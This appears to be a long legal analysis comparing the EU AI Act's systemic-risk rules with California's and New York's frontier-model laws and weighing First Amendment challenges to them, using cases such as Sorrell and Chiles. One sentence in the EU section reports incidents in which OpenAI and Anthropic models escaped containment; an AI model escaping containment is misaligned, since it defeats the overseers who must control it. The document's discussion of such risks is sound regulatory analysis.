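### Designation and the criteria in Annex XIII

The Commission can also bring a model in by its own decision. Under Article 51(1)(b), it may designate a general-purpose model whose "capabilities or an impact" are equivalent to those of a high-impact model. It can act on its own initiative or after a *qualified alert*, a formal warning from a panel of independent scientists. Either way it must take into account the seven criteria in Annex XIII, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* sets out in full:

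- (a) the number of parameters
- (b) the quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens
- (c) the training compute, or estimates of the cost, time or energy that training took
- (d) the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state of the art for each kind
- (e) benchmarks and evaluations of capability, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and which tools it can use
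- (f) its reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model
- (g) the number of registered end users

The first three criteria in the annex concern how the provider built the model, only (d) and (e) concern what it can do, and the last two concern how many people use it. The annex assigns the criteria no weights and doesn't require a model to meet them all, so two officials could reach different conclusions from the same evidence. The European Commission says in its guidance on AI agents that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive".

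The reach criterion departs most clearly from a pure test of ability. A mediocre model that 12,000 European companies have built into their customer service would satisfy the presumption in (f). The presumption covers only market impact, so the Commission would still have to decide whether that impact is equivalent to that of the most advanced models. This question was hard enough that the Commission's research service commissioned a separate study from outside academics, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025).

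The Commission does not appear to have used this power yet. Members of the scientific panel, whose alert could start the process, took up their posts only in June 2026. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from November 25, describes the panel's work so far and mentions no designation. The panel has helped write questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models escaped containment.

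### Notification, rebuttal and reassessment

*Article 52* requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the requirement, or of learning that it will meet it. Companies reserve computing power long before they use it, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. A company planning a run of 3 × 10^25 operations must therefore notify the Commission while it is still planning the model. A company planning 9 × 10^24 does not have to notify at that stage, but it must keep counting, because later reinforcement learning that adds 2 × 10^24 would bring the total above the 10^25 threshold.

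The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method behind it. The estimate must be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's best judgment.

When it notifies the Commission, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, for example by showing that it lacks high-impact capabilities. The provider should supply benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model doesn't exist yet. The Commission also strongly advises adding details such as the architecture, the training data and the tools the model will use. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must manifestly call the presumption into question. The Commission will also consider how far the model's training compute exceeds the 10^25 threshold.

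The other way is to concede the capabilities and argue that the model is safe anyway. The Commission has left little room for this argument because it refuses to count mitigations. Suppose a provider trains its model to refuse every question about nerve agents, so that an evaluator who asks gets nothing useful. The Commission would probably treat the refusals as a mitigation, and the model would still be classified as having systemic risk. The provider could still cite them later as evidence that it is managing the risk properly.

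If the Commission intends to reject a provider's arguments, it gives the provider a draft of the decision, a chance to respond and access to the file. The provider's duties continue in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day it tells the provider, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment six months after the decision, giving "objective, detailed and new reasons", and can ask again six months after any refusal. Article 52 has no similar procedure for a model classified through the compute presumption. This gap is odd because the capability test compares models with one another, and every model eventually falls behind. The provider of an aging model classified this way would have to persuade the Commission to reopen the matter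 without a clear right to demand it.

### Why the threshold has not moved

Only the definition of high-impact capabilities adjusts automatically as the field advances. The 10^25 figure changes only if the Commission amends it through a *delegated act*, a rule that the Commission adopts under powers in the original law and that the EU's Parliament or Council can block. The Commission has said it could raise the figure or add thresholds so that the presumption still covers only the most advanced models.

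In February 2026, the legal publisher LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal Commission note that made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for the year and gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. Experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold, but by April the Commission still had not committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). Bertuzzi also reported that observers expected tens of models to exceed the threshold in the following months. The consolidated text of late July still sets the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations.

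If the threshold stays fixed as the most advanced models improve, the presumption will cover more and more models that are not among the most advanced. Their providers will have to notify the Commission and then rebut the presumption. Rebuttal, intended as an exception for rare cases, could become a routine part of releasing a mid-sized model, and the Commission would have to measure capability far more often than the drafters expected.

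### Which risks count as systemic

The categories of systemic risk mainly determine what a provider must look for once its model is classified as having systemic risk. They also affect whether the model is classified that way when the provider tries to show that it presents no such risk.

Recital 110 of the Act lists many examples of systemic risk. Some resemble parts of the American definitions, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking and loss of control. But it also lists harm to democratic processes, disinformation, and the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content". A recital explains a law and creates no duty by itself, though EU courts use recitals to interpret the articles.

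Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which providers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter lists four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offense; and *harmful manipulation*. Harmful manipulation covers a model that helps someone use persuasion, deception or personal targeting to distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the same four risks and adds threats to fundamental rights.

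California and New York don't treat false content or manipulation as risks in their own right. If a campaign consultant used a chatbot to send two million voters individually tailored lies about where to vote, the states' definitions wouldn't apply, because nobody would die and no property would be damaged. A European provider would have to consider that use before releasing the model.

Evaluators can test a model's hacking ability by observing what it does, but to assess manipulation they have to find out how persuasive its words are, perhaps by measuring how far people change their minds after talking to it. An American legislature that copied the manipulation category would be regulating on the basis of speech and its effect on listeners.

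### How a provider can challenge its classification in court

A provider that fails to persuade the Commission can go to the EU's courts. Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a company ask the General Court to annul a decision addressed to it, normally within two months. The company can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Both a refusal to accept a rebuttal and a designation should qualify as such decisions. A provider that passes 10^25 operations and offers no arguments may have no decision to challenge, because the Act classifies its model automatically.

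The provider could argue that the Commission misread the evidence, failed to give reasons or denied it a proper hearing. It could also argue that Article 51 itself is unlawful. The deadline for challenging the Act directly passed in 2024, but a company can still make that argument when it contests a decision based on the Act. The provider's duties continue during the case unless the court suspends them.

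Disputes may also begin with enforcement. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can demand access to a model's weights for an evaluation, and in urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings. Before imposing a fine, it must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

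A free speech argument would rest on the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the EU. Article 11 protects freedom of expression, including the freedom to receive and impart information, and Article 16 protects the freedom to conduct a business. Companies can rely on both. But Article 52(1) of the Charter (not to be confused with Article 52 of the AI Act) allows the EU to limit these rights if the limit has a basis in law, respects the essence of the right, and is proportionate. A proportionate limit genuinely serves a recognized public interest and goes no further than necessary.

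The content of speech can affect how a court weighs a restriction on it, but EU law does not presume that content-based laws are invalid or apply a separate tier of review to them. In *Philip Morris Brands* (2016), the Court of Justice upheld a ban on certain claims on cigarette packs, even where the claims were true. In *RT France v Council* (2022), the General Court upheld a ban on broadcasts by a Russian state-funded channel. The Council had imposed the ban because of the channel's propaganda about the invasion of Ukraine. Both courts accepted that the measures restricted expression but found the restrictions proportionate.

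A provider would therefore gain little by proving that the capability test depends on what its model says. It would do better to argue that the burden is excessive, for example because an outdated threshold covers models that pose no unusual danger. The Commission would answer that the provider can rebut the presumption. Proportionality also affects how heavy the duties are. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a European Commission study of the Code's rules on who inside a company manages risk, uses proportionality to interpret those rules.

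### Three invented models under the three laws

The rule of thumb for compute makes it possible to run a model through all three laws before anyone has trained it:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

*Active parameters* are the ones a model uses to process each token. A dense model uses all of its parameters, while a "mixture of experts" model uses only a fraction. A mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters might have 100 billion active ones, so using the total would overstate its compute tenfold. The European Commission's version of the formula uses total parameters, but the Commission offers it only for dense models. The formula covers only the main training run, so a developer would have to add the compute used for any fine-tuning.

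| Invented model | Training compute | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large: 400 billion active parameters, 50 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^26 | Presumed to have high-impact capabilities | Frontier model |
| Medium: 100 billion active parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^25 | Presumed to have high-impact capabilities, with a better chance of rebuttal | Not covered |
| Biology-only: 5 billion active parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 3 × 10^22 | Not a general-purpose model | Not covered |

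The large model is just over the American threshold and at twelve times the European one. If its developer had revenue of $2 billion last year, the developer has the full set of duties in California, and will have them in New York from January 2027 if it develops, deploys or operates the model there. If the developer's revenue was only $50 million, it has only the basic American duties. Revenue does not affect the model's classification in the EU.

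The medium model would need more than eight times as much compute to be covered by California's or New York's law, whatever its benchmark scores. In the EU, its provider must notify the Commission, then decide whether to contest the classification. The provider has a reasonable case, because the model's compute is only 20% above the threshold and its scores are well behind those of the leading models. The case would probably fail if the provider had distilled the model from a much stronger one and its scores were close to the best.

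The biology-only model learns from DNA and protein sequences and produces new ones. It can't hold a conversation or write software. The California and New York laws exclude it because it uses far too little compute and is not a foundation model designed for general output. The EU's capability test doesn't cover it either, because Article 51 and the Commission's power to designate apply only to general-purpose models. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, but the Commission can use that criterion only for a model that also does many other things. Training the biology model with thirty times as much compute would not change this, since the guidelines treat a specialized weather model trained with about that much compute as out of scope. Even if the biology model could design a more contagious virus, neither the frontier rules of California and New York nor the EU's rules for general-purpose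 models would require its developer to look for that risk.

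## What did Sorrell decide, and how could it be used against an AI law?

*Sorrell v. IMS Health* began as a dispute about sales visits to doctors. Drug companies send representatives called detailers to visit doctors with samples and studies and persuade them to prescribe a particular drug. The visits are expensive, so companies mostly use them to promote profitable brand-name drugs. A detailer sells more effectively when she knows what a doctor already prescribes. Pharmacies have that information because they record who wrote each prescription, and many sold these records to data miners, firms that analyzed them and leased reports on doctors' prescribing habits to drug companies.

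Vermont restricted this trade in 2007. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc* (2011) describes three prohibitions. Without the doctor's consent, pharmacies, health insurers and similar businesses could not sell records that identified the prescriber, nor let anyone use the records to market a prescription drug. Drug companies also needed the doctor's consent to use the records for marketing. The law still allowed use of the records for health care research, enforcing insurers' lists of preferred drugs, telling patients about treatment options, and law enforcement. The same act funded a program to teach doctors about cost-effective prescribing, including about brand-name drugs whose patents had expired.

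Three data miners and an association of drug manufacturers sued. The trial court upheld the law, but an appeals court struck it down. Another appeals court had upheld similar laws in Maine and New Hampshire as restrictions on conduct, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sorrell v. IMS Health, Inc* (2011), and the Supreme Court took the case to settle the disagreement. It ruled 6–3 against Vermont.

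### Why the Court treated a data rule as a speech rule

Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, started with the text of the law, which allowed researchers, but not detailers, to obtain the records. Marketing is speech with a particular content, so the law disfavored speech because of its content. It also disfavored particular speakers, the drug manufacturers. Vermont changed its reading of the sales ban at oral argument, but the Court found the law unconstitutional on either reading.

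The Court then looked at the law's purpose. Vermont's legislature had formally found that drug marketing often worked against the state's own goals, and that debate about the safety of medicines was "frequently one-sided" because brand-name companies spent so much on marketing. The trial court had also found that drug manufacturers were essentially the only paying customers for the data. The Court concluded from this that the law discriminated by viewpoint in practice, since universities could apparently use the same records to argue for generic drugs. It added that even a neutrally worded law can fail if its purpose is to suppress speech, as when a government requires two years' notice for parade permits in order to stop a demonstration.

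Vermont argued that its law was ordinary commercial regulation. The Court agreed that such regulation can affect speech incidentally. For example, a ban on racial discrimination in hiring may force an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign, and a ban on outdoor fires may stop someone from burning a flag. But Vermont had aimed its law at certain content and speakers. The state also argued that it was only limiting access to information that existed because of government rules. The Court replied that the records were in private hands, and that restricting how people use information they already have affects their right to speak.

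Vermont's last defense, that selling data is conduct rather than speech, matters most for AI. The appeals court in the Maine and New Hampshire cases had called prescription data a commodity with no more claim to protection than "beef jerky". The Supreme Court answered that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech" under the First Amendment, and cited earlier cases about beer labels and credit reports.

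A developer would certainly quote that sentence, but the decision didn't depend on it. The Court found only "a strong argument" that prescription data is speech. It didn't decide whether the data should be an exception, because Vermont would have lost even if the records were just a commodity. It compared the law to one banning trade magazines from buying ink, which would burden what one kind of publisher can print even though ink isn't speech.

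### What might have saved Vermont's law

The Court assumed that Vermont's interests in medical privacy, public health and lower costs were significant. The privacy argument failed because the law let pharmacies share the records with anyone, for almost any purpose except marketing. A law that allowed disclosure only in a few narrow and well-justified circumstances, as federal medical privacy law does, would have been "quite a different case". Vermont's law might therefore have been easier to defend if it had restricted more information without favoring some speakers over others.

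Vermont's arguments about health and cost failed because the law pursued those goals by making detailers less persuasive. A state cannot restrict truthful speech out of fear that people who hear it will make bad decisions, and Vermont never claimed that the detailers' speech was false or misleading. This reasoning doesn't carry over easily to a rule on weapons. When a state worries that a chatbot will explain how to stabilize a nerve agent, its concern is that the instructions will work, not that they will persuade anyone. The Court also left room for exceptions in "circumstances far from those presented here", citing a case on incitement to lawless action.

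The Court required "heightened" scrutiny but never said which test it was applying. It held that Vermont would lose under either the commercial speech test or a stricter one. The *Cato Supreme Court Review* article *Sorrell v. IMS Health* describes the decision's meaning for First Amendment doctrine as hard to determine. A developer can therefore cite *Sorrell* to ask for more than rational basis review, but the case doesn't establish that strict scrutiny applies.

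Justice Breyer dissented, joined by Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Elena Kagan. He argued that the law affected expression only by withholding data that would have helped companies write better sales pitches, and that it didn't forbid or require anyone to say anything. He would have asked whether the harm to speech was out of proportion to the regulatory benefit, and would have deferred considerably to the legislature.

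Breyer worried mainly about the effect on other laws. Electricity regulators review what companies say about electricity, and drug regulators can stop a manufacturer from suggesting an unapproved use while letting an independent researcher advise against it. Such rules depend on both content and speaker. If that were enough to trigger heightened scrutiny, Breyer thought, judges would again strike down economic regulation they disliked, as they had in the early twentieth century. MTSU's *Sorrell v. IMS Health (2011)*, an encyclopedia entry, records his warning about a "Pandora's Box". An AI company that used the case to avoid safety testing would be an example of what he feared.

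### The relabeling argument

The *relabeling argument* is the claim that a rule presented as governing products or conduct in fact governs information because of its content. A developer could build it from *Sorrell* like this:

1. A model's weights or outputs, or the distribution of them, are speech or information that the First Amendment protects.
2. The law's trigger depends on what that information conveys.
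3. The law burdens the information for that reason.
4. A court must therefore apply heightened scrutiny.

Suppose a state barred companies from releasing "any model that can help a person build a weapon". A developer would argue that its model's answers about weapons are information, and that the law both defines the banned models by those answers and bans them because of those answers. The state could respond that the model is a product, but Vermont lost in Sorrell after similarly arguing that the data was a commodity.

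The developer must establish all of the first three premises, so the state needs to defeat only one. Premises 1 and 3 are the hardest to establish against California's and New York's current laws.

### Whose speech is a model?

Law professors Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein reject premise 1 in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. They wrote in 2024 about SB 1047, when the bill still referred to hazardous capabilities. They argue that no human writes a model's weights or can read them. Experts needed months and a great deal of computation just to begin working out what happens inside a medium-sized model. In their view, weights therefore fail the Supreme Court's test for conduct that counts as communication, which asks whether someone meant to convey a particular message and whether the audience would probably understand it.

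The professors make a similar argument about outputs. A chatbot can describe the mating behavior of the western corn rootworm even though its developers almost certainly know nothing about it. It may rank Paul as the best Beatle when everyone at the company disagrees. Because developers build these systems to generate almost any statement, the professors don't think a particular answer is the developer's message, or the user's. But they accept that courts should strike down a law forbidding AI output that criticizes the government. They would treat general-purpose AI as a tool for expression, which gets some protection, but less than speech itself.

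Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, takes the opposite view of model weights. He describes a language model as data that represents a huge collection of human speech, and people choose what goes into that collection and how heavily each part counts. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts will answer differently from one trained only on MSNBC's. Copyright law protects compilations because of the choices their compilers make, and he thinks the First Amendment should do the same. He doesn't think it matters that people can't read weights directly, because they can't read the etchings on a CD either, and those still hold music.

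Paradis relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a decision on Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but a majority said that protected expression includes "presenting a curated compilation of speech originally created by others". Paradis asks why the same editorial judgment should lose protection when a company exercises it over training data.

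One answer is that social media users see the compilation itself, in the posts that the company kept, while a chatbot's users read new text shaped by millions of documents they will never see. The company is therefore more like a teacher choosing a reading list than an editor publishing an anthology. Its choice of sources may still be expressive, but that doesn't make every later answer about chemistry the company's own speech.

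The majority in *Moody* also left open how to treat feeds that respond only to what users do online, without applying any standards of the company's own. Justice Amy Coney Barrett went further in a concurrence, suggesting that technology may weaken the connection between what a platform does and the rights of the people behind it. She asked whether a human being has made "an inherently expressive choice" if a platform's owners let an AI tool decide which posts are hateful. The online guide *Is AI Chatbot Output Protected Speech Under the First Amendment?* includes this passage.

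*Sorrell* helps the developer against part of the professors' argument. Nobody writes a pharmacy record to convey an idea either, yet the Court found a strong argument that such records are speech. If information can be speech without an author who has something to say, the corn rootworm example is weaker than it seems. But people can read a pharmacy record, while a file of weights is meaningless to them until a computer runs it, so *Sorrell* fits outputs better than weights. Releasing weights also raises a problem that courts have already met with computer code, which can perform functions as well as express ideas.

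Paradis's theory is also broader than a developer challenging capability triggers needs. He thinks strict scrutiny should apply to laws that target a language model's size, development or distribution, whatever the model can do. Yet he accepts that existing doctrine would support a law against AI systems generating instructions for making illegal drugs. A weapons clause might therefore be easier to defend than a compute threshold on his account, because he thinks the government has more freedom to regulate instructions.

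### The reader's claim

If readers have the right Sunstein describes to receive answers, Premise 1 may hold even if neither the model nor its developer is a speaker. *Sorrell* gives this some support, because the companies that sued wanted pharmacy records they didn't have, and the Court held that the restriction burdened the companies' own speech. A toxicologist who uses a chatbot to write papers could make a similar complaint.

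This approach suits critics of AI regulation who would rather not argue that machines have rights. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* quotes one advocate's warning that, without protection for outputs, a government could order chatbots to recognize only two genders. Barthold (2026) also argues from consequences in *AI and the First Amendment*, saying that treating AI output as speech is clearly better than letting the government decide what a model may say. But both arguments are about censorship of opinions, which Salib and his coauthors also want courts to stop. They don't show that instructions for growing a pathogen deserve the same protection. Salib and his coauthors add that courts often apply only intermediate scrutiny when a case concerns tools for expression or the rights of listeners.

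### What courts have said about chatbots and feeds

A judge addressed the question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida lawsuit by a mother who alleged that a chatbot caused her 14-year-old son to kill himself. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. It compared its chatbots to characters in video games and to people on social media, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. The mother's lawyers cited *Miles v. City Council of Augusta* (1983), in which an appeals court declined to recognize the free speech rights of a talking cat.

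In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let much of the case go ahead. WUFT (2025), a Florida public broadcaster, reported that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". *When Chatbots Talk*, by midwesterncitizen, quotes her as writing that the company had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She drew on Barrett's concurrence in *Moody*. But she also held that the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech".

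Those two rulings are hard to reconcile, because a right to receive speech is of little use if the thing received isn't speech. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, called the decision unfortunate. The decision may not have much influence, because Conway was ruling on an early motion and left the question open, and the parties announced a settlement in January 2026, before any appeals court had reviewed her view. A similar dispute has begun in a case against OpenAI. A widow says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University, and she has asked a federal court to reject the company's First Amendment defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

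Personalized feeds are the closest comparison outside AI. In August 2026, a federal court in San Jose refused requests from several large technology companies in a case about their platforms. The title of Techdirt's very critical article, *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), sums up the ruling as protecting a company's decision to block speech but not its decision to recommend it. If that distinction applied to chatbots, a model's refusal to discuss nerve agents might be the developer's protected choice, because refusing resembles blocking. An answer might have no protection, because it is tailored to one user, much like a recommendation. Capability tests mostly examine answers. But this is one trial court's ruling, and recommending someone else's video is different from writing a new explanation.

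Courts could also decide separately which parts of AI are speech. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, told a congressional briefing in September 2026 that some of what developers do to create chatbots is expressive. She rejected both the idea that everything about AI is speech and the idea that nothing is, according to a transcript from NetCaucus (2026). On that view, a company's written instructions about how its chatbot should discuss abortion could be protected expression, even if the chatbot's ability to troubleshoot a chemical reaction is not.

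### Can the state call it conduct?

If outputs count as speech, a state will probably argue that its law regulates conduct and affects speech only incidentally. *Chiles v. Salazar*, the 2026 decision on Colorado's conversion therapy ban, makes that argument harder. Two lower courts had accepted Colorado's claim that the ban regulated conduct, applied only rational basis review, and refused to block it. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in an opinion by Justice Neil Gorsuch.

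The Court held that courts must ask whether a law regulates speech in the case before them, whatever the law usually targets. Colorado's ban also covered physical treatments such as electric shocks, and the counselor didn't object to that part. The Court relied on *Cohen v. California* (1971), in which the state had used a law against disturbing the peace to punish a man for the words on his jacket. It also relied on *Humanitarian Law Project*, in which the government had used a law that mostly covered conduct against people who wanted to give advice.

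A developer could use this method to choose a favorable case. It would object only to applying SB 53's weapons prong to a chatbot that answers questions, and not to the prongs on autonomous cyberattacks and loss of control, which look like conduct. NetChoice, a technology trade group, has already read *Chiles* broadly, announcing that the "labeling game" is over.

The state can still argue that a law's burden on speech is incidental, and the U.S. Supreme Court has described two situations where that argument works. The law may restrict speech because it is integrally related to unlawful conduct, as with an offer to sell contraband. Or it may restrict expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to the conduct's message, as with a fire ban that also covers flag burning, an example the Court took from *Sorrell*.

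The link to unlawful conduct is much stronger for weapons than it was in *Chiles*, because building a nerve agent for an attack is a serious crime, whereas Colorado agreed that what the counselor's clients wanted to do was legal. But the link depends on who asks for the instructions. The instructions may be part of a crime if a terrorist gets them, but no crime follows if a graduate student gets the same text for a thesis on arms control. A law that assesses the model's abilities doesn't distinguish between these users.

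In 2024, Salib and his coauthors used the fire ban comparison to argue that a state may restrict model weights because of what they do, regardless of what they express, just as it may stop protesters from burning effigies during a dry year. The comparison works well for a model that breaks into a computer network. It is weaker when the danger comes from what a model explains, because instructions are useless to someone who can't understand them, while a fire spreads whether or not anyone understands the protest.

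Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote a concurrence that would help a state defend an AI law. She agreed that Colorado had favored one viewpoint, since its law let counselors affirm a minor's gay identity but not try to change it. But she wrote that a law that depended on content without favoring a viewpoint would raise "a different and more difficult question", and that the Court sometimes relaxes its scrutiny when it sees no real risk that officials are suppressing ideas. Her reasoning seems to fit a rule about weapons assistance at least as well as the rules for doctors and counselors she was discussing, because expert help with a pathogen counts under SB 53 whatever the person asking believes. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, would have given states more room to regulate medical treatment even when they discriminate by viewpoint.

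However, *Chiles* doesn't support premise 1, because it doesn't establish that a chatbot's answer is speech. The decision limits how a state can describe speech, but the speaker in that case was a human being using the spoken word, which the Court called perhaps the "quintessential" form of protected speech.

### How well Sorrell fits a law that mostly requires reports

Vermont's law stopped people from selling and using information, while SB 53 lets a developer release a model regardless of what information it contains, unless the developer's own framework prohibits the release. Premise 3, that the law burdens information because of what it conveys, is therefore much harder to establish than it was in *Sorrell*.

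The developer can reply that a law can burden speech without banning it, and that the Court repeated in *Sorrell* that content-based burdens must survive the same scrutiny as content-based bans. Testing a frontier model for weapons knowledge takes money and expert time. A company might also decide that training its model to refuse chemistry questions is easier than explaining an alarming test result to the public. The Court looked at how Vermont's law worked in practice, so evidence that developers were removing lawful answers to avoid trouble would matter.

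But most of SB 53's burden doesn't depend on the content of a model's output, since a large developer has the same duties even if its model can provide almost no information about toxins. The Vermont law in Sorrell denied prescribing records only to people who wanted them for marketing. SB 53 would resemble that law only if it put duties on developers whose models produce text about chemistry and exempted those whose models produce only poetry.

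If developers are speakers, the revenue threshold singles out some of them. *Sorrell* cites a 1983 case, *Minneapolis Star*, in which the Court struck down a tax on ink and paper that only a few large newspapers had to pay. A developer could compare itself to those newspapers. The comparison is weaker if California can show that it chose large companies because they can afford the work and build the most powerful models, and not because it disliked what they say, which was Vermont's reason for choosing drug manufacturers.

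SB 53's exclusion for publicly accessible information could help either side. A developer would argue that California, like Vermont, leaves others free to use the same information, since a chemistry professor can publish a procedure that would count against a chatbot. California would answer that the exclusion exempts material the public can already get, so the law focuses on help that people can't easily find elsewhere. In Sorrell, the wide availability of the records undermined Vermont's claim that its law protected privacy.

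A developer challenging California's law would also have less evidence of viewpoint discrimination, because the legislature's findings are about catastrophic risk from powerful models. In Sorrell, Vermont's legislature had complained in its findings that one side was winning an argument, and the U.S. Supreme Court used those words to show that Vermont's law discriminated by viewpoint.

The deployment bans in SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act would have been closer to *Sorrell*. If the risk came from what a model could explain, either ban could have kept that explanation from the public. Minnesota has since gone further by banning "nudification" tools, which use AI to remove the clothes from people in photographs. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the ban in July 2026, according to Masnick and Gellis in *strict scrutiny*, a collection of Techdirt posts. Masnick dislikes the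 tools but calls the law "ridiculously overbroad". That lawsuit challenges a prohibition on what software may produce, whereas a challenge to SB 53 would have to start from duties to assess and publish. The developer's stronger complaint against SB 53 may be that the state is making it speak.

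## Are compute thresholds safer than capability criteria?

SB 53 imposes duties on a company only once it sets out to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer might challenge that threshold first. The challenge would be difficult because anyone can calculate the number of operations without reading the model's output. Under *Reed* and *City of Austin*, that makes the rule content-neutral on its face.

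In *Regan v. Time, Inc.* (1984), the Supreme Court upheld federal limits on the color and size of pictures of money, which had to be black and white and noticeably larger or smaller than real bills. The limits survived because they made counterfeiting harder whatever the picture was for. The Court struck down a separate clause that allowed such pictures only for purposes such as news and education, because an official would have to judge a picture's message to apply it. A compute threshold resembles the limits on color and size. Paradis also compares rules on a model's size to a law on the color or resolution of an image, but wants strict scrutiny for them. To defeat a threshold after *Regan*, a developer would need to base its challenge on the reasons for the number or the companies it affects, rather than on the number itself.

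### The purpose behind the number

Under *Reed*, even a neutrally worded law is content-based if the government can justify it only by referring to content. In its findings, as reproduced by AGORA, California's legislature warned that advanced systems "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks", and gave hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. A developer could cite these findings to argue that California chose 10^26 because it expected larger models to contain more knowledge about pathogens, and that the threshold is therefore a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

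California would cite *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989) in response. New York City required performers at a bandshell in Central Park to use the city's sound system and technician, to keep concerts from disturbing people nearby. The Supreme Court called the government's purpose "the controlling consideration" and asked whether the city had acted because it disagreed with a message. The Court found that it had not, so the rule was neutral even if it affected some performers more than others. California likewise wants to prevent deaths and doesn't disagree with anything a model says about pathogens. Two of its three examples, hacking and loss of control, mostly concern what a model does.

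The biological example is harder for the state to defend, because a chatbot contributes to a biological attack mainly by explaining things. *TikTok v. Garland* suggests how a court might treat a law with mixed purposes. Congress feared that China would collect Americans' data and secretly manipulate what they saw, and the second fear is arguably about content. The Court concluded that Congress would have passed the law to prevent the data collection alone, and upheld it on that basis. California could likewise argue that it would have passed its law to address hacking and loss of control alone, if the record supports that. But Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, had serious reservations about calling the TikTok law content-neutral.

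### The revenue threshold

Companies could argue that California's $500 million revenue threshold treats speakers unequally, since two companies with equally capable models can have different duties. Courts are wary of such distinctions because a legislature can use them to burden the people most likely to express a message it dislikes, as the Supreme Court found Vermont had done in *Sorrell*.

Unequal treatment alone does not trigger strict scrutiny, however. In *TikTok*, Congress named a single platform in the statute, and the Court still applied intermediate scrutiny. It found that TikTok's scale and its exposure to a foreign adversary's control justified the special treatment. The Court drew on *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), a case about cable operators, which reserves strict scrutiny for laws that favor some speakers over others because of the content of their speech. A $500 million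 revenue threshold isn't tied to any particular opinion or subject. To get strict scrutiny, a developer would need evidence that legislators picked the figure to catch a company whose models they disliked.

### A burden on a few large companies

*Minneapolis Star* (1983) is a greater legal risk for the states, because the newspaper won without showing any bad motive. Minnesota taxed the ink and paper that publishers used but exempted the first $100,000 worth each year. In 1974 only 11 publishers owed the tax, and the company that sued paid about two-thirds of the total. The Supreme Court objected that the state had created a special tax for the press, and that the exemption concentrated it on a few large newspapers, which gave officials a way to threaten them.

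A developer would argue that computing power is to it what ink is to a newspaper, and that the state has written a special rule for a handful of companies. That rule may cover even fewer companies than Minnesota's ink tax did. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on a federal bill with similar definitions, estimates that the bill's top tier would contain roughly five companies.

The Supreme Court narrowed that precedent in 1991, in *Leathers v. Medlock*. Arkansas had extended its general sales tax to cable television while leaving newspapers and magazines exempt. The Court upheld the tax because it applied to about a hundred cable systems carrying all kinds of programs and posed no danger of suppressing particular ideas. SB 53 poses no obvious danger of that kind either. But it is closer to Minnesota's tax in that it isn't a general law like a sales tax and covers far fewer than a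 hundred companies.

California's best reply is that a state that wants to know about the risks of frontier models can only ask the companies that train them. In *Minneapolis Star*, by contrast, Minnesota wanted revenue, which it could have raised by taxing every business. The Court also left room for special treatment justified by some special characteristic of the press.

This reply supports the compute threshold better than the revenue threshold. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to keep the definition of a large frontier developer aimed at "well-resourced" companies, and its findings include a concern about burdening smaller ones. Minnesota also argued that large publishers could better afford to pay, but the Court doubted its sincerity because the state had not given similar relief to small businesses in general. California has a better record, since its consumer privacy law,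 for example, also has a revenue threshold. But that threshold is in the tens of millions of dollars, while a company with revenue of $400 million, which is not small in the usual sense, would fall below SB 53's threshold.

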